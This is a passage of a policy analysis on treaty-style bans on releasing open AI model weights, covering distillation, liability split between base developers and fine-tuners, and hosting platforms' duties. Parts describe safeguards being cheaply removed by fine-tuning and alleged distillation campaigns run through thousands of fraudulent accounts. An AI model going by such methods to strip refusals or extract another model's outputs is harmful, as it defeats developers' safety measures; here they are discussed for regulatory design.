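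But if students inherited their teacher's full compute, even trivial student models could exceed the threshold. A schoolchild might train a model with ten million parameters on 100 million tokens of bedtime stories written by E's teacher. This training takes 6 × 10^15 operations, less than a billionth of the threshold. Adding the teacher's compute would put the model ten times over the threshold and the child in breach of an international treaty. Web pages also contain plenty of text written by AI models, so nearly every new language model would inherit some compute from other models.

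Adding only a share of the teacher's compute doesn't solve this. If the share equals the fraction of the student's training tokens that the teacher generated, less than a thousandth of the teacher's 10^26 is added to F's total, which leaves it at about 7.1 × 10^24. All of the 10^26 is added to the schoolchild model's total, because the teacher generated every story in its training data.

The teacher's compute is also a poor measure of how much the teacher improves the student. Busbridge and colleagues found that a stronger teacher can produce a weaker student, and F might use E's model only to translate documents. F usually can't look up the teacher's compute either, because developers of closed models often keep it secret.

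A compute-based ban should therefore count the compute used for writing and scoring, leave out the teacher's training, and require a capability test for students that the count could miss. For example, it could require a test whenever the teacher is above the threshold and the student's own cumulative compute is above a tenth of the threshold. Under this rule, F would need a test but the story model would not. The one-tenth limit has to apply to the student's whole lineage, because the distillation run alone may be as small as the one that produced R1's students.

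A ban based on capability needs fewer changes. F has trained a new model, so the model must pass the same test as any original developer's. If F had instead distilled E's teacher into A's published base for less than the testing budget, the test of A's base should already have covered the result. For that test, the tester would have to try distillation from the strongest available teacher as well as fine-tuning and merging.

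### New York's distillation clause

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. It also covered any model made by applying "knowledge distillation" to a frontier model, if the distilled model's own computing cost more than $5 million.

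The $5 million minimum excluded trivial students without requiring anyone to add up the teacher's compute. At MIRI's price, F's student would cost about $7 million and count as a frontier model, provided E's teacher exceeded both limits for teachers. The story model would not count. As with SB 1047, a minimum in dollars exempts more students as computing gets cheaper. The minimum also covered only the final training run, so a student like R1's, built on somebody else's base for very little money, would have been far below it.

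The definition of distillation left other gaps. It covered "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". F could make its student the same size as the teacher, or argue that a student scoring ten points lower is not equivalent. F could also use reinforcement learning with the teacher as the judge, and say that this was not supervised learning. The clause also applied only to students of a model over 10^26 operations, so it did not cover a student's student.

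In any case, F would have had no duties. The act placed them on "large developers", who had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. F had spent $7 million. The clause therefore mainly affected large companies that distilled their own models.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the original article and replaced it with one that no longer mentions distillation.

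The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it counts the original training and any "material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". F has not modified any of E's models, so the count for its student model starts with F's own training. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, verified on 14 November 2026, has the same wording.

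### Open, licensed and copied teachers

A lawfully published teacher should be below the threshold unless it came out before the ban. Its student will usually be below the threshold too, though the student may slightly outperform the teacher, and its developer may train it further. Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's works especially badly here. If A's public model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and F's student took 7 × 10^24, the total is 1.5 × 10^25, so releasing the student would be illegal even if it were worse than the teacher that everyone can already download. Old models above the threshold, such as Kimi K3 if the ban were set at two trillion parameters, are more dangerous teachers because nobody can recall them.

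Distillation from a closed teacher is better documented when the teacher's owner permits it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a legitimate method that leading companies routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models. A company that distils its own teacher knows how much compute both models took and what the teacher can do. If E instead allows F to train on its outputs, the contract can require F to test the student before publishing it and give E the right to see the results.

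F might also copy a closed teacher against its terms of use. This may be a breach of contract or theft of trade secrets, but permission doesn't change how dangerous the student is, so the release ban should apply the same threshold either way. Permission matters more when a court decides whether E shares the blame.

### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude. It alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 of these to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, and said it had high confidence in each attribution. These are claims by a competitor, based largely on account records that outsiders cannot examine.

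Even 150,000 exchanges would be 150 times as many examples as s1K contains. Anthropic also alleged that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, the method that New York's definition might have missed. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, they totaled 16 billion tokens, close to the 10 billion in the example above. Counting the teacher's writing would therefore barely change a student's total, even for copying on the scale Anthropic describes.

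The accusations reached the White House after Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote on 22 July that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model. He also alleged that Moonshot had used export-restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions.

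A Moonshot executive had denied the distillation accusations the day before and credited K3's gains to the company's own architecture. The Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios' comments "entirely unfounded". Some researchers doubted that Fable had been publicly available for long enough before Moonshot finished K3. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, also did not think distillation could explain away K3's performance. His scepticism carries some weight because OpenAI competes with Moonshot. K3 may have learned something from Fable and still owe most of its ability to Moonshot's own work, but the published evidence does not establish how much came from each.

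The industry letter defending open weights, published two days after Kratsios' post, also defended distillation. PPC Land reports that the signatories called it a widely used technique for improving and evaluating models, and asked policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. They wanted targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful extraction. Amodei accepted that remedy, though he disagreed with the signatories about much else.

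In September, Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. OpenAI made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. At 1,000 tokens each, the exchanges Anthropic reported would take a teacher the size of E's about 8 × 10^22 operations to generate, still less than one per cent of a threshold of 10^25.

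Governments have been slower to write rules about distillation itself. In April, before K3, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. A draft would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly extract results from American models and consider sanctions against them, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that distillation is not illegal, and that Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in July talks with American officials but were open to acting against intellectual-property theft.

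The Commerce Department's rule of 19 November restricts large amounts of computing that overseas data centres provide to Chinese companies, but it does not regulate distillation. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects limits on computing to hurt the large initial training runs for flagship models. He expects measures against distillation to have a quicker effect, on the updates released between flagship models.

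The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes letting American companies cooperate against distillation without risking antitrust cases. In return, the companies would publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests. Those models would be convenient teachers for distillation, because anyone could see their full output probabilities.

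### Whether the teacher's developer should answer for the student

If F distills E's model without permission and publishes a student model above the threshold, E has published nothing and may regard itself as the victim. Making E liable regardless of fault would make every company that sells access to a strong model liable for what its most dishonest customers do. A company could not avoid this risk by being careful. Anthropic concedes that it can often identify the accounts distilling its models only after they have done a great deal of it. According to The Business Times' anonymous source, Moonshot responded to tighter safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic by distilling Google's and Meta's models instead.

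On the other hand, only E can see the requests arriving. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's alleged campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. A developer that detects a campaign that early could warn the authorities in time for the student to be tested, or at least for hosting platforms to be alerted. If E has no duties, it could also let an associate "steal" its outputs and publish a student that E itself was forbidden to release.

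The original RAISE Act has a useful test for when a developer is responsible for what others do, although it concerned serious harm and not unlawful publication. A developer was responsible for harm someone else caused only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm. The act also required large developers to describe how they would test whether a model could be "used to create another frontier model".

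The test gives sensible results for E. Its teacher was probably a substantial factor in what the student can do, and after the accusations of 2026 no large developer can claim that copying is unforeseeable. The case would depend on E's precautions. E should be liable if it ignored thousands of coordinated accounts that were obviously collecting training data, but not if it looked for such accounts, closed the ones it found and reported what it knew. Lack of control is no excuse if E licensed its outputs to F knowing that F would publish a student above the threshold.

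The developer of an open teacher has no customer accounts to monitor. Once the developer has lawfully published the weights, F can run the teacher on its own machines and collect as many answers as it likes, so the developer could not comply with a duty to detect distillation.

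## Dividing responsibility between the derivative's publisher and the original developer

A developer cannot see who fine-tunes, merges or distils its published weights, but it can choose what to publish and how thoroughly to test it first. In the case from the first section, A trained a model just below the release threshold, and B fine-tuned it past the threshold and uploaded the result to the platform H. At MIRI's rough price for computing, A spent about $99 million on training and B about $2 million.

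To divide responsibility between the derivative's publisher and the original developer, a drafter needs to know who could have prevented the release, who knew enough to see the problem, and who could afford the tests. The drafter also has to guess how people will behave under the rule.

### Holding only the publisher liable

The case for holding B alone liable is that B controlled whether a model above the threshold became public, since it could have kept its file private. The California Chamber of Commerce used similar reasoning against SB 1047, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The Chamber wanted liability to rest with the user who intended harm, arguing that a developer could not foresee or block every use of its model.

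B may know less than this reasoning assumes. It knows what training it added, but perhaps not what data A used or what A's tests found. In the Centre for the Governance of AI paper *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out that a modifier can disable a model's safety features by accident. They also think that a modifier who holds the weights, as B does, is better placed to find and reduce risks than one who fine-tunes through a company's online service.

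The cost of testing is a bigger problem. A million-dollar test would add 1 per cent to A's training costs and 50 per cent to B's, and B is large for a modifier. Many other modifiers are students and hobbyists, and a regulator would struggle even to count them.

The rule would also give A no reason to be careful. A could stop just under the threshold, add safeguards that anyone can remove, and leave the legal risk to whoever removes them.

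### Holding the original developer liable for every derivative

The original developer has more money than the derivative's publisher and understands the base model better, but after release it can do nothing to reduce the chance that someone's derivative will be above the threshold. If people make 10,000 derivatives, and each independently has a one in 10,000 chance of being above the threshold, the chance that at least one of them is above it is about 63 per cent.

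A rival could deliberately put A in breach by fine-tuning A's model past the threshold and uploading it under a false name. A careful company would respond by not publishing at all, or might publish under a licence that forbids modification. Such a licence would restrict only honest users, because dangerous ones would ignore it.

### How SB 1047 moved

An early version of SB 1047 came close to this rule. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it treated a capability as hazardous even if the capability would appear only after fine-tuning. It excluded "entirely independently trained" models from its definition of a derivative but did not specify how much fine-tuning turned a derivative into a new model. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, thought this omission could make a developer who published weights fully liable for unrelated models that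 others later trained on top of them.

In June 2024, an amendment made fine-tuners responsible if they used more than 25 per cent as much compute as the original training. The original developer had to give them enough information to tell whether they had passed that point. The Assembly committee soon replaced the percentage with a fixed number of operations, equal to nearly a third of the compute that brought a model under the bill.

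The committee's analysts doubted that a developer could guarantee its model's safety against everyone who stayed below that number. According to leaked and possibly unreliable specifications, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, 30 per cent of which is about four trillion. OpenAI said that its models' behaviour began to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. The original developer would therefore have been responsible for fine-tunes up to about 20 million times that size.

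According to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, the August amendments eased the original developer's duty but also narrowed the cases in which responsibility passed to a fine-tuner. The developer no longer had to give "reasonable assurance" that its models were safe. It only had to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, which is based on what a sensible person would have done in the same circumstances. A fine-tuner became responsible only if its work also cost more than $10 million and a single developer had done all of it. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a fine-tuner who spent less had no obligations under the bill.

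The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) still placed substantial duties on the original developer. The developer's written safety plan had to explain how its tests allowed for later modifications. The developer also had to take reasonable care to implement safeguards that would prevent its model and any derivatives from causing mass casualties or comparably severe harm. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would cause such harm. It did not have to shut down copies outside its control or report incidents that affected only other people's derivatives.

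The bill's wording may have left a gap for the cheapest derivatives. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" if the fine-tuning stayed within the compute limit and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that definition excludes a $5,000 fine-tune that removes a model's refusals, although thezvi's guide describes all fine-tunes below $10 million as the original developer's responsibility. A court might have closed the gap by relying on the duty to test for modifications. A safer cost limit would exempt small fine-tuners but not the original developer.

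### Whether the duty would end open release

The Chamber of Commerce objected that developers might be liable for uses they could not control, and that this would make it harder for them to publish models openly. Supporters answered in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that a developer could still publish any model the bill covered, provided it ran safety tests and reached a reasonable judgement about the results.

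In his post on the June amendments, thezvi argued that there are practically no rules for open models if a developer's responsibility ends as soon as anyone fine-tunes the model, because the developer can add precautions that are trivial to undo. It could make its model refuse almost everything, pass the test, and rely on users to restore the useful version within days.

This reply is convincing for safeguards. If anyone can strip them out for a few thousand dollars, as the House committees estimated for one Chinese model, publishing a model with safeguards is effectively the same as publishing it without them. The reply is much less convincing for abilities that someone else adds at great expense. A can remove its own model's refusals before release and test the result, but it cannot try every $40 million training run that someone else might attempt.

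The Chamber was still partly right, because a duty of reasonable care would end some open releases. If the base model is very dangerous without its refusals, and no known safeguard withstands cheap fine-tuning, reasonable care means keeping the weights private. A release threshold is meant to prevent such releases. The Chamber's complaint is stronger if the same duty also deters developers whose models are well below the threshold.

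### Limiting the developer's liability to foreseeable modifications

A narrower rule would make A liable only for modifications it could foresee, much as the original RAISE Act would have done for harm caused by others.

"Foreseeable" is too vague a standard on its own. Every developer can foresee that somebody will fine-tune its model for hacking, but few can predict how well the fine-tuning will work. The fixed-budget test described earlier provides a measurable standard. If the budget is $1 million, A is responsible for whatever a competent tester could make of its model for that amount, using the best methods known on the day of release. B's $2 million run exceeds the budget, so B is responsible for the result.

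If B had needed only $50,000 to make a derivative above the threshold, either A's tester missed something or B found a method that nobody knew about in March. A should be liable if it skimped on testing, but not if the method was new.

### Dividing the duties in the EU

The EU already divides some duties between an original developer and a modifier. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a modifier that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute is a provider only for its modification. The original provider therefore remains responsible for documenting the rest of the model.

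Those who modify models with systemic risk have to do much more than those who modify other models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, they must meet the systemic-risk duties in full and notify the Commission.

A release ban should keep this distinction between paperwork and safety. A and B can each easily describe their own training, but a safety test has to cover the whole model. In the earlier example with a threshold of 60, A's base scored 48 and B's adapter raised it to 63. If A certified only the base and B only the adapter's effect, nobody would have tested the combined model that the public could run.

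B also needs information from A. In the EU, model providers must normally give documentation to companies that build on their models. But the European Commission exempts providers of models under a free and open-source licence if the weights, architecture and usage information are public and the model has no systemic risk. A could not normally use this exemption, because its model took about 9.9 × 10^25 operations to train and the EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25. The developer of a smaller base model, trained with 8 × 10^24 operations for example, might qualify, and its modifiers would have the weights but no right to the documentation. A ban on open release should require the developer of any model close to the release threshold to publish the model's training compute and test results, because a modifier can't comply without them.

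### A filter for modifiers

Williams and colleagues considered regulating people who modify models, regulating original developers, and relying on existing tort law (the law of civil compensation for harm) with voluntary guidance. They expect rules for original developers to be necessary, and would add rules for modifiers only if serious harm continued. They found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, though they suspect this is partly because harm is hard to trace back to a modification.

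Williams and colleagues were considering closed and open models together, which affects how far their preference applies here. An original developer that offers fine-tuning through an online service can monitor it, vet the customers, and cut off anyone who misuses it. Williams and colleagues concede that many such duties would be impractical for open models. Once the original developer has published its weights, only the derivative's publisher can decide whether the derivative goes online, so the case for regulating that publisher directly is stronger.

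Tort law would come too late, because courts usually award compensation after someone has suffered harm, and a court order cannot retrieve weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Williams and colleagues add that victims may struggle to prove which developer was careless.

If governments did regulate modifiers, the paper suggests asking up to three questions about each of them:

1. Did the regime already cover the original model?
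2. Did the modifier knowingly make a significant change to its safeguards?
3. If not, did the modifier have other reasons to believe that the risk might now be unacceptable?

A modifier is covered if the answer is yes to the first question and to at least one of the other two. It would have to register with the authorities, then show that it had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or had brought the risk back down. Some modifiers could avoid repeating the original developer's work by showing that their version stays within the original's "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use.

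B is exempt at the first question because A's model was below the threshold. Williams and colleagues intended this, since they wanted duties on modifiers to reinforce the rules for original developers without extending those rules to models outside the regime. They also admit that a weaker model might become dangerous after substantial improvement, which is the case a release ban has to cover.

The filter works better without the first question. An explicit warning from the original developer is one reason for belief. Another is that the derivative has become much more capable at tasks used in high-risk fields. If B trained the model on network attacks and saw its scores rise, B had reason to test it.

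The third reason is heavy use of compute, and the paper suggests starting as high as ten per cent of the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, that is 10^25, or five times what B used. Compute alone would be a poor warning sign. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning typically used less than one per cent of the original training compute, and most of the techniques studied improved scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

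### Who pays for the tests and answers for mistakes

The original developer should pay to test the base model, because it chooses to publish the model and can spread the cost over a much larger project. The derivative's publisher should pay for a second test only if the derivative falls outside what the first test covered.

The fixed budget can make testing costs unfair. In the earlier example of modifiers who each spend $300,000, the fourth may face a test that costs three times as much as its training. It could decline to publish, or stop at a cheap early stage of testing if the result is clear. A fee on all large releases could cover part of the cost for modifiers that do neither. The fourth modifier should not be exempt because it can't afford the test, since its lack of money doesn't make the model safer.

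When a test turns out to be wrong, the reason for the error should determine who is liable. If the original developer hid results or gave the tester a weaker version of the model, the developer should be liable for the resulting harm, including harm from derivatives made by people who relied on the test. If the developer was honest and the tester was careless, the tester should be liable. SB 1047 would have fined auditors up to $50,000 for a first deliberate or reckless violation of its auditing rules, which is a weak deterrent when a single test may cost $1 million. The developer's fine could have reached ten per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, or $20 million for a model that took $200 million of computing to train.

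Sometimes everyone will follow the best available procedure and still be wrong. Nobody deserves punishment in that case, but the authorities should withdraw the exemption that A's test gave to cheap derivatives and warn anyone building on the model.

### A publisher who did not know

B may honestly say in November that it did not know its model could break into networks. Under strict liability, B would still be liable because it published a model above the threshold. Under an actual-knowledge standard, the prosecutor would have to prove that B knew. A safe harbour protects a publisher that meets certain conditions, such as passing a proper test, from penalties if the model later turns out to be above the threshold.

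Suppose a publisher thinks its derivative has a one per cent chance of being above the threshold. A $10,000 test detects 80 per cent of such models. The fine is $2 million, and the authorities eventually discover every breach. Under strict liability, publishing untested carries an expected fine of $20,000. Testing reduces that to $4,000, because the test misses one in five models above the threshold.

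| Rule | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a test |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $20,000 | $14,000 |
| Liability only for actual knowledge | $0 | $10,000 |
| Strict liability with a safe harbour | $20,000 | $10,000 |

The actual-knowledge standard discourages publishers from testing, because a test costs $10,000 and may give them knowledge that makes publication illegal. The safe harbour gives the strongest incentive to test, because a publisher whose model passes can no longer be fined.

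None of these rules has much effect on a publisher with little to lose. If B has only $50,000, a one per cent chance of losing it all is an expected loss of $500, and B won't spend $10,000 on a test to avoid that. This matters less than it seems for most small publishers, because A's test already covers them.

The treaty could better frame the offence as publishing without a required test, whatever the model turns out to be capable of. B may not know whether its model is above the threshold, but it always knows whether it ran a test. The treaty would require one once spending along the lineage exceeded the budget, or once the publisher had reason to believe the derivative was dangerous. If B skipped a required test, this would also settle the date of its breach as 1 September, when it uploaded the file. The laboratory's finding in November would only show how serious the breach was.

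A publisher may be unable to find out how much of the budget its predecessors used. It should be able to rely on their published records unless it has grounds to doubt them. If there are no records, it should have to test the model or treat it as having already used the whole budget, for the same reason that the EU substitutes a fixed figure when the original compute is unknown. Otherwise people would have an incentive to lose the records.

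The safe harbour needs strict conditions. An independent tester should examine the exact file that B publishes, and B must disclose the base model and how B changed it. B should lose the protection if it knew about a dangerous ability that the test had missed. The safe harbour should protect B from a fine, but B should still have to take the file down when the authorities find that the model is above the threshold. SB 1047 similarly allowed fines for safety violations only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but let a court order a developer to change its behaviour before then.

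This arrangement will sometimes leave a dangerous model public and nobody punished. That is a real drawback, but strict liability would not recall the model either. It would penalize a publisher who had already complied with the law, and it would give honest publishers less reason to pay for good tests.

### Anonymous publishers

If the derivative's publisher uploads it from a throwaway account and cannot be found, a rule that binds only the publisher achieves nothing. Holding the original developer liable instead would again let a rival sabotage the developer's release, because the rival could publish a derivative anonymously and leave the developer liable for it.

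Dividing liability by budget limits the damage when a derivative's publisher is anonymous. A's test should already cover cheap derivatives, so A has a duty to anticipate them whoever makes them. An expensive derivative is harder to make anonymously, because B's $2 million of computing leaves contracts and invoices.

SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to record a customer's identity, means of payment and internet address, but only if the customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill. B's run was far too small for that. A treaty meant to identify anonymous modifiers needs a lower limit, perhaps the budget at which a derivative requires its own test. MIRI's draft would also identify B, because it requires advance approval for runs above 10^22 operations.

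Some people have good reasons to hide their names, such as researchers who criticise a powerful company or government. They could register with a trusted authority and publish under a pseudonym. Registration need not apply to small modifications that A's test already covers. Rules for how a platform should handle a large model from an unknown uploader belong with H's other duties.

### Work split among affiliates

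A developer could set up a subsidiary and have it do the last two per cent of the training. Williams and colleagues describe a similar loophole, in which a subsidiary fine-tunes a model on data that its parent company is barred from using but the subsidiary is not. They suggest holding responsible whoever has economic authority over the work, even if another legal entity carries it out.

EU rules give A a reason to have a separate company make its updates. The one-third threshold applies only to downstream companies, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains, so A remains responsible for any updates it makes itself. However, the Commission's phrase "on behalf of" would cover work that A had asked for. In a joint project, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator but sometimes the consortium itself, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

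SB 1047 also defined a "person" to include a group of people acting in concert, so several companies that planned one training project together could count as one developer. The bill required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to avoid liability and that structure would otherwise frustrate penalties or other remedies. Under joint liability, the state could collect the whole penalty from whichever company had the money.

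The bill also voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability to somebody else in exchange for access to its products. Open models usually come with a licence, so without this rule A could make every downloader promise to pay A's fines. That promise would be worthless from anyone who couldn't afford the fines, such as a student. Williams and colleagues mention such agreements as a possible way to allocate risk. The agreements may work between two large companies, but they should not reduce what A owes the state.

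Proof that the original developer and the derivative's publisher coordinated will usually come from payments, shared staff or early access to the weights. A developer has not coordinated with a publisher merely by putting out a fine-tuning guide that the publisher followed. If the developer gave the publisher computing power and a training plan before release, the law should treat their two training runs as one. A treaty has to apply this rule across borders, or developers will publish derivatives through subsidiaries in countries where the law considers only the company named on the upload.

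### A base model that was lawful when released

Suppose the original developer tested its model honestly before release and found it below the threshold. Three years later, better methods let anyone take the model past the threshold for $50,000. The developer did nothing wrong at the time and cannot recall the weights, so punishing it now would not remove any copies. It would also make every developer that releases a model liable for what later research makes possible.

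The law should judge A by what a competent developer could have known on the day of release, but it can still give A duties after that. If A learns that a cheap modification makes its model dangerous, it should report this to the authorities, although SB 1047's duty to report incidents would not have covered derivatives outside A's control. A should also stop distributing the model from its own page if the authorities decide that it no longer qualifies for open release. Copies will remain elsewhere, but fewer people will come across the model by accident.

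The same should apply when a state lowers the threshold. Owners of existing pages need notice and time to remove the files, and should face a penalty only if they ignore the deadline. Anyone who publishes a new derivative after the change has to comply with the new threshold, even if the base model was lawful under the old one, because they can still decide not to upload.

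## What hosting platforms can be required to do

A publisher that wants strangers to find its model usually needs a hosting platform. The platform can stop downloads of a derivative model even if the publisher refuses to delete the file or has disappeared, so platforms are an obvious target for regulation under a ban on open release.

### What a platform knows about an upload

A hosting platform has the weights file, the uploader's account details, the uploader's description of the model, and a count of downloads. The description may name a base model, but the uploader can leave the name out or get it wrong. The platform seldom knows how much compute was used to make the model, and it can't tell what the model can do without testing it.

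The file does show how many parameters the model has. Under a compute threshold, that is enough to clear most uploads. If no developer trains on more than 100 trillion tokens, the 6ND formula gives the size of the smallest dense model that can reach 10^26 FLOP:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^14) ≈ 1.7 × 10^11

The formula puts the cut-off at about 170 billion parameters. A model with seven billion would have to train on 2.4 quadrillion tokens to reach the threshold. A hosting platform could run this check automatically on every upload. Some models use only part of their weights on each token, so counting all the weights overstates their compute. The platform would therefore hold back a few lawful models, but it would not miss any models above the threshold for that reason. The cut-off should still be well below 170 billion, because the formula leaves out the compute used to generate answers during reinforcement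 learning. For an adapter, the platform would have to count the parameters of the base model.

A capability threshold offers no such shortcut, since a small model can learn a great deal from a strong teacher. Testing every model on Hugging Face would cost billions, by the earlier estimate. Reading each model's page would be cheaper. At half an hour for each of the 200,000 text-generation models in that estimate, it would take 100,000 hours, or about 57 people working full time for a year. A large company could afford that, but its staff would learn only what the uploaders claimed.

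### How platforms have moderated models so far

In the summer of 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model, on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan message board known for far-right hate. He uploaded the result to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) recounts that the company had no policy for such a case. Three days after the upload, its chief executive wrote that he did not support the experiment, but that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features that let visitors run it with one click. The staff eventually blocked all access to GPT-4chan but left GPT-J, the base model, alone.

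One user objected that "a model is a tool", and Gorwa and Veale think this makes models harder to moderate than posts or pictures. A model can contain illegal material memorised in training, but people can also use it for purposes its uploader never considered. Someone could use GPT-4chan to harass strangers, or a researcher could use it to build a hate speech filter. Hugging Face told the US government in 2024 that platforms set their rules for the model, not for each use of it. Once a user has downloaded the weights, the platform can't see what the user does with them.

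GPT-4chan was easy to recognise because Kilcher made a video about it. B's derivative could be harder to recognise, because B could describe it as a coding assistant, and that description might be true.

Even when harmful models are easy to recognise, a written policy may do little to stop them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) identified almost 35,000 models for making deepfake images, most of them on Civitai, a platform for image generators. People had downloaded them just under 15 million times since Civitai launched in November 2022. Additional data on the models suggested that many were meant to produce sexual images of people who had not consented. The platforms' terms of service ostensibly prohibited such content, but the researchers found loopholes and weak enforcement. They think they saw only a fraction of the problem, because many people keep such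 models on their own machines or share them privately.

### Requiring a declared lineage

The lightest duty would be to refuse any upload unless its publisher names the base models and states how much compute and money went into changing them. H would need to add a few fields to its upload form, and an honest student could fill them in within a few minutes. H would not have to verify the answers, although it could reject obvious mistakes, such as an adapter whose matrices don't fit the named base model.

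False declarations will get through, but they are still useful to a prosecutor, because a publisher who declared a fine-tuned copy of A's model to be "trained from scratch" can't easily call the false statement an oversight. If the publisher doesn't know the lineage, H should record it as unknown, and under the rule suggested earlier the model then counts as having used up its whole testing budget.

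A declaration from a throwaway account is worth much less. This hardly matters for a small modification, because A's test already covers it. H should hold back a model above the size cut-off until an authority has the uploader's identity or an accredited tester has certified the exact file. H could safely publish an anonymous upload that has a certificate, since the test result doesn't depend on who made the model.

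### Removing a model after a notice

The EU's Digital Services Act, the main European law on online platforms, works by notice and action. A host is not liable for illegal content that its users store if it doesn't know about the content and removes it promptly after finding out. Anyone can send the host a notice about such content. A host that removes content must give the uploader reasons. Governments may not oblige hosts to monitor everything they store.

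Gorwa and Veale wrote in 2024 that neither platform law nor AI law properly covers model marketplaces. The Digital Services Act does seem broad enough to cover weights, because it defines illegal content as any information that breaks EU or national law. But it is hard to apply, because a notice gives a host knowledge of illegal content only if a careful host could see that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. A complaint about a pirated film can meet this test, but a complaint that a model took 1.01 × 10^26 operations to train does not, because the host can't check the figure.

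A treaty should require a hosting platform to remove a model as soon as a government laboratory finds it above the threshold. If the platform receives a private complaint instead, it should pass the complaint to the authorities, who can decide whether the platform must restrict the model while they investigate. Hugging Face can already "gate" a model, so that users have to ask for access, and a platform can lift the gate if the complaint turns out to be wrong.

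This duty places little burden on a platform. Errors mostly harm publishers, because a rival could file false complaints about a lawful model. If someone frequently sends plainly unfounded notices, the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to stop processing that person's notices for a time, after a warning. A treaty should include the same requirement.

### California's ban on knowingly hosting certain systems

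California has passed a law that bars hosts from offering some models. Its AI Transparency Act requires companies to put a "latent disclosure", machine-readable data about the system that made the content, into AI-generated images, video and audio. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) extended the act to any website or app that offers a generative system's weights or source code for download. From 1 January 2027, such a platform must not "knowingly make available" a system that does not place the required disclosures. The bill sets no minimum size for platforms, so it could cover a university's download page as well as Hugging Face.

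At first the duty to place disclosures applied only to providers of systems with more than a million monthly users, so few models could have put a host in breach. A bill, SB 1000, removed that minimum and took effect when the governor signed it on 30 September 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). This is a large change for hosts, because their duty now appears to cover any image, video or audio generator that Californians can download, including a hobbyist's fine-tuned copy. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) had described the change in a June draft as one of several "minor adjustments".

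The word "knowingly" limits the damage, but it also gives platforms a reason to stay ignorant, just as an actual-knowledge standard discourages publishers from testing. Another Californian law, AB 621, sets a stricter standard for sexual deepfakes. According to MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others*, it covers intermediaries that knowingly facilitate or recklessly aid the creation or spread of such images, which could include hosting providers. Under a recklessness standard, H would be liable if B boasted on the model's page that it could break into networks and H ignored the claim.

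AB 853 sets a fine of $5,000 per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation for AI providers, large online platforms and makers of cameras and recorders, but the clause does not mention hosting platforms. If offering one model for a year is a single violation, H would pay $5,000. If each day is a separate violation, H would pay about $1.8 million. A treaty should specify how to count a host's violations. It should also use one term for a host throughout. AB 853 defines a "GenAI hosting platform" but places the duty on a "GenAI system hosting platform". A Californian court will probably treat these as the same thing, but translators working on a treaty might not.

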